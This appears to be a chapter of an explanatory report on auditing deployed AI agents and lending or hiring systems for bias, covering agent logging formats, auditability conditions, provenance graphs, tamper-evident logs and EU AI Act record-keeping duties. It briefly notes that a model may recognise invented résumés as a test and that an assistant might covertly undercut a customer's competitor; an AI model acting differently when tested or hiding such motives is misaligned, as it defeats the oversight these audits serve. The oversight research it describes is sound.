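In the first case, the stream shows a gap that has nothing to do with names. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the qualification is reasonable. The second system discriminates, but the approval rates don't show it because B's applications are stronger. In the third case, even the average result of the paired test may be zero, so the auditor has to look at each job separately.

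The stream can also reveal a problem that the pairs miss. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose in a résumé can reveal a person's group even after the name is removed. If a model reacts to wording, changing the name may make no difference, even though real applicants from one group still do worse. The auditor can write more pairs that vary the wording, but must then decide, as counterfactual fairness also requires, which differences come from group membership and which reflect ability.

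A model may also recognize invented résumés as a test. An auditor with access to both the log and the system can instead rerun real applications from the log under different names. The results then apply to the people who applied, but they still cover only the cues the auditor changed.

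## Deployed systems: what audit logs record and what the law requires

An auditor who reruns a logged application under a different name needs to know which model and instructions the lender used for the original decision. If either has changed since, a different answer may have nothing to do with the name. Ordinary agent logs often omit these details.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging format for AI agents. This invented entry follows that format, with the start and end of one call combined. It records the pricing assistant's answer to A's question about a logo.

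```
event id    7f3c-22            surface   operational
agent       pricing-assistant  trace id  a91e   span id  04
time        2026-11-12 09:14:07 UTC
method      suggest_price      status    complete
arguments   1 (text)
result      text
duration    2.1 s
```

The entry shows when the assistant answered, how long it took and that nothing crashed. It omits the question and the price because the format stores summaries of each call's input and output. The entry would look much the same whatever A had asked, so an auditor could not tell which runs to compare. Other entries from the same run would supply some of the missing information.

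| What the auditor needs | Why | What the format records |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, with instructions and earlier turns | To find runs in which A supplied the same thing | A summary; separate entries can hold the text sent to the model |
| Model and prompt version | Another version may answer differently | The model, but no listed field for the prompt version |
| Sampling settings | They change how often each answer comes up | No listed field |
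| Tool results | To hold them fixed in a replay | Summaries, such as the number of rows a database returned |
| State shared with other users | To know what B's data were, and to change them | The query and a summary of the response |
| Condition under test, such as a test notice | To sort runs into the groups being compared | No listed field |

AlSayyad and colleagues designed the format for debugging and security monitoring, where a summary is often enough. They also ensured that a logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible for a working product but means the agent can act without leaving a complete record.

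Some of the missing items are awkward to log in any format. Copying the whole shared store at every answer would be wasteful, so an operator might number the store's versions and log the number. This helps only if the old versions still exist. If another company hosts the model, the auditor can replay a run only while that company still offers the same version of the model.

### Five conditions for an auditable agent

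In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records and then emails someone information it should not have disclosed.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | It records a database call without the query or the result |
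| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Did the action break a rule? | It has no field for a person's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that made the call, but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Someone could edit it without leaving a trace |

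Checking a rule against a log can end in "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if none of the relevant steps records a field that the rule needs, the result is always "undecidable", however many events the log contains. For example, if a rule requires approval for payments and the log has no approval field, even ten million logged payments cannot show whether an agent obeyed the rule.

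Even a log with every field filled in is not enough to check requirements that compare runs. The framework covers rules that a machine can check within one execution, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Even if the scheduling assistant met all five conditions, its log would not show whether the slot it offered depended on the hidden reason.

To support their argument, Nian and colleagues used their own tools to scan six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that systems with such flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure record-keeping, and a project can check its inputs badly and still log everything.

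Another of their tools, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record with the full arguments, the output and the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Since a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, this delay is not a good reason to log less detail. Replay takes at least a hundred times as long as the check and the record together, because it has to run the model again.

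Nian and colleagues also looked at what an auditor can recover without the logs, for example when someone has pasted the agents' joint output into an email. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers stripped, it scored 22% to 24% on identifying the agents, against 0% to 4% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this is about as good as guessing unless the score is stricter than a simple hit rate. Even perfect attribution would not restore the tool results or shared state that a replay needs.

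### What a provenance graph adds

A plain log lists events in order, and an auditor has to infer which events influenced others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording these connections. It describes a run as a graph that links documents, tool outputs and memory items to the steps that produced or used them.

Their most useful distinction for an auditor is between support and influence. A tool output or a false memory can influence a decision or action without supporting it. In Log 1, the public price guide supports the recommendation of $280, but B's price may still have influenced it.

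A graph can show that the model had B's price, but not whether the answer depended on it. If the graph is complete and shows that nothing in the run read B's data, however, then B's data cannot have affected that answer. An auditor can therefore use the graph to decide which runs to replay and what to change in them.

A complete record is hard to achieve, though. The vLLM flaw that sent one customer's cached data to another was in the software that serves the model, so a graph of the agent's own steps would probably have missed it. The research is also at an early stage. Wang and colleagues found that no benchmark in their catalog tests the complete chain of provenance, and that few systems report any protection against tampering.

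### A tamper-proof log of one run

Nian and colleagues rank logs' protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries without relying on the operator's system.

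None of this provides a second run for comparison. The honest assistant and the one that undercuts B could each produce Log 1 with a valid signature. A signature also does not prove that the logger recorded everything that happened.

Protecting logs from tampering still matters a lot for comparisons. Without it, an operator could delete one half of a witness pair undetected, or change the measured gap in a stream of loan decisions by dropping some refusals. An auditor who compares a replayed run with the original also has to trust the record of the original.

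### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Annex I covers others that are safety components of products such as medical devices. An assistant that gives designers pricing advice would probably not count as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
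|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | Make it able to record events automatically over its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use it | Monitor its operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

"Over its lifetime" refers to the system's ability to record, not to how long the records must be kept. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page and the European Commission's *Article 26* page give the retention rule in almost the same words. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

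Article 12 requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published non-binding practical advice to fill the gap until European standards are ready.

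The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera image against a database. For these systems, the European Commission page on Article 12 lists four items that logs must include at minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include input data from searches that found no match. An auditor would also need that data to check whether the system misses people from one group more often than others.

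None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 alone but sets new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit.
- **2 August 2028** for products covered by Annex I.
- **2 August 2030** for older systems intended for use by public authorities.

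Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a system released in early 2027 for years without having to keep these logs. The Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

The three articles do not require anyone to compare or replay runs. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for harmful bias, which will often mean comparing groups, but the logging articles do not explicitly require logs to make this possible. An authority could argue that they require it implicitly, because the risks that logs must help to identify include risks to fundamental rights, and a log that cannot reveal discrimination arguably fails at that. It is hard to predict whether a court would read a duty to record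 comparable runs into the phrase "events relevant for".

### Could an authority order the missing runs?

Authorities will have to get a second run from the system itself, and the Act gives them some ways to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets used to develop it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and audits based on the provider's material have not settled the matter.

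Article 77 offers a more direct route to paired runs. Its third paragraph, as quoted in the commentary *Article 77* (2024), covers cases where the documentation cannot show whether someone's fundamental rights were violated. An equality body, for example, may then ask the market surveillance authority to organize technical testing of the system. Rerunning applications with one trait changed is an obvious example of such testing, though the paragraph does not mention replay. The 2026 amendments do not change this paragraph.

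The amendments give broader powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. It supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can order an operator to give access to its system and to keep any data needed for an investigation, and it can appoint independent auditors. An operator that refuses can be fined. A chatbot from the company that trained its model would normally fall under these powers, but a bank's credit software built on another company's model would not.

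An auditor whom no authority has appointed gets no access from these provisions and depends on the operator's permission.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle than legal authority. The logging articles do not require a provider to keep an old model in working order, so an investigator who arrives in the eighth month may find neither the logs nor the system that produced them. An order to retain data would then come too late to preserve either.

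### Keeping runs and protecting privacy

Cross-run monitors need records of old runs, but data protection law requires organizations to delete personal data once they no longer need them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not resolve this conflict, because data protection law takes precedence over it.

The argument for keeping runs is that deletion can destroy the only evidence. A woman whose loan application fails cannot know that a man with a nearly identical application got the loan. If the lender has deleted his file, an auditor cannot learn this from the log either. Customers like her may not complain for months, so a short retention period favors the lender.

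However, a log that supports replay contains the very data the privacy requirement is meant to protect. To let an auditor test whether B's price affected the advice to A, the operator would store B's price next to A's question, and an intruder or a curious employee could read both. Most runs will never be part of a witness pair, so most customers would bear this risk without any benefit.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods, but they do not establish which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit. Much depends on what the auditor wants to compare:

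- **Approval rates.** A fairness monitor can work from running counts, so the lender can delete each application once it has counted it. The drawback is that nobody can later check the counts or divide the applicants into different groups.
- **Exact matches.** The operator can replace each question and answer with a fingerprint made with a secret key. Two runs with the same question fingerprint and different answer fingerprints are a witness pair if the system is deterministic and has not changed. The method fails for similar applicants and reworded answers, because changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint.
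- **Immediate replay.** The operator reruns a sample of conversations straight away with an invented price for B, and keeps only the results. This costs extra computation, and an outside auditor has to trust the operator's account of what it did.

Immediate replay looks like the best of these for language models. It works despite varied wording if the operator repeats each run often enough, and the long-term record need not contain anyone's real secrets. Simple redaction is less promising, since a log with B's prices blacked out cannot show whether those prices differed between two runs.

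Testing for discrimination is also difficult because a lender that never records ethnicity cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity. EU law gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. Collecting the protected data for an audit can reveal discrimination that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it also creates a list that could do serious damage if someone stole or misused it.

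The European Union tried to accommodate both concerns in the same 2026 amendments by adding Article 4a, which is already in force. It allows companies to process specially protected data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Companies must use safeguards such as pseudonyms, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, including systems that are not high-risk.

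The condition about synthetic data favors paired tests. An auditor who changes the name on a résumé doesn't need to know any real applicant's ethnicity, so a company would struggle to justify using sensitive data for that test. Measuring approval rates among real applicants does require such data, and because those rates can reveal problems that paired tests miss, there is a good argument that some processing is strictly necessary.

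Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data. On a plain reading, this prevents an outside auditor from seeing the list of applicants' ethnicities. The auditor could still give the lender a program to run on the lender's own computers and receive only the approval rates, but would then need a way to check that the lender ran it on the complete log.
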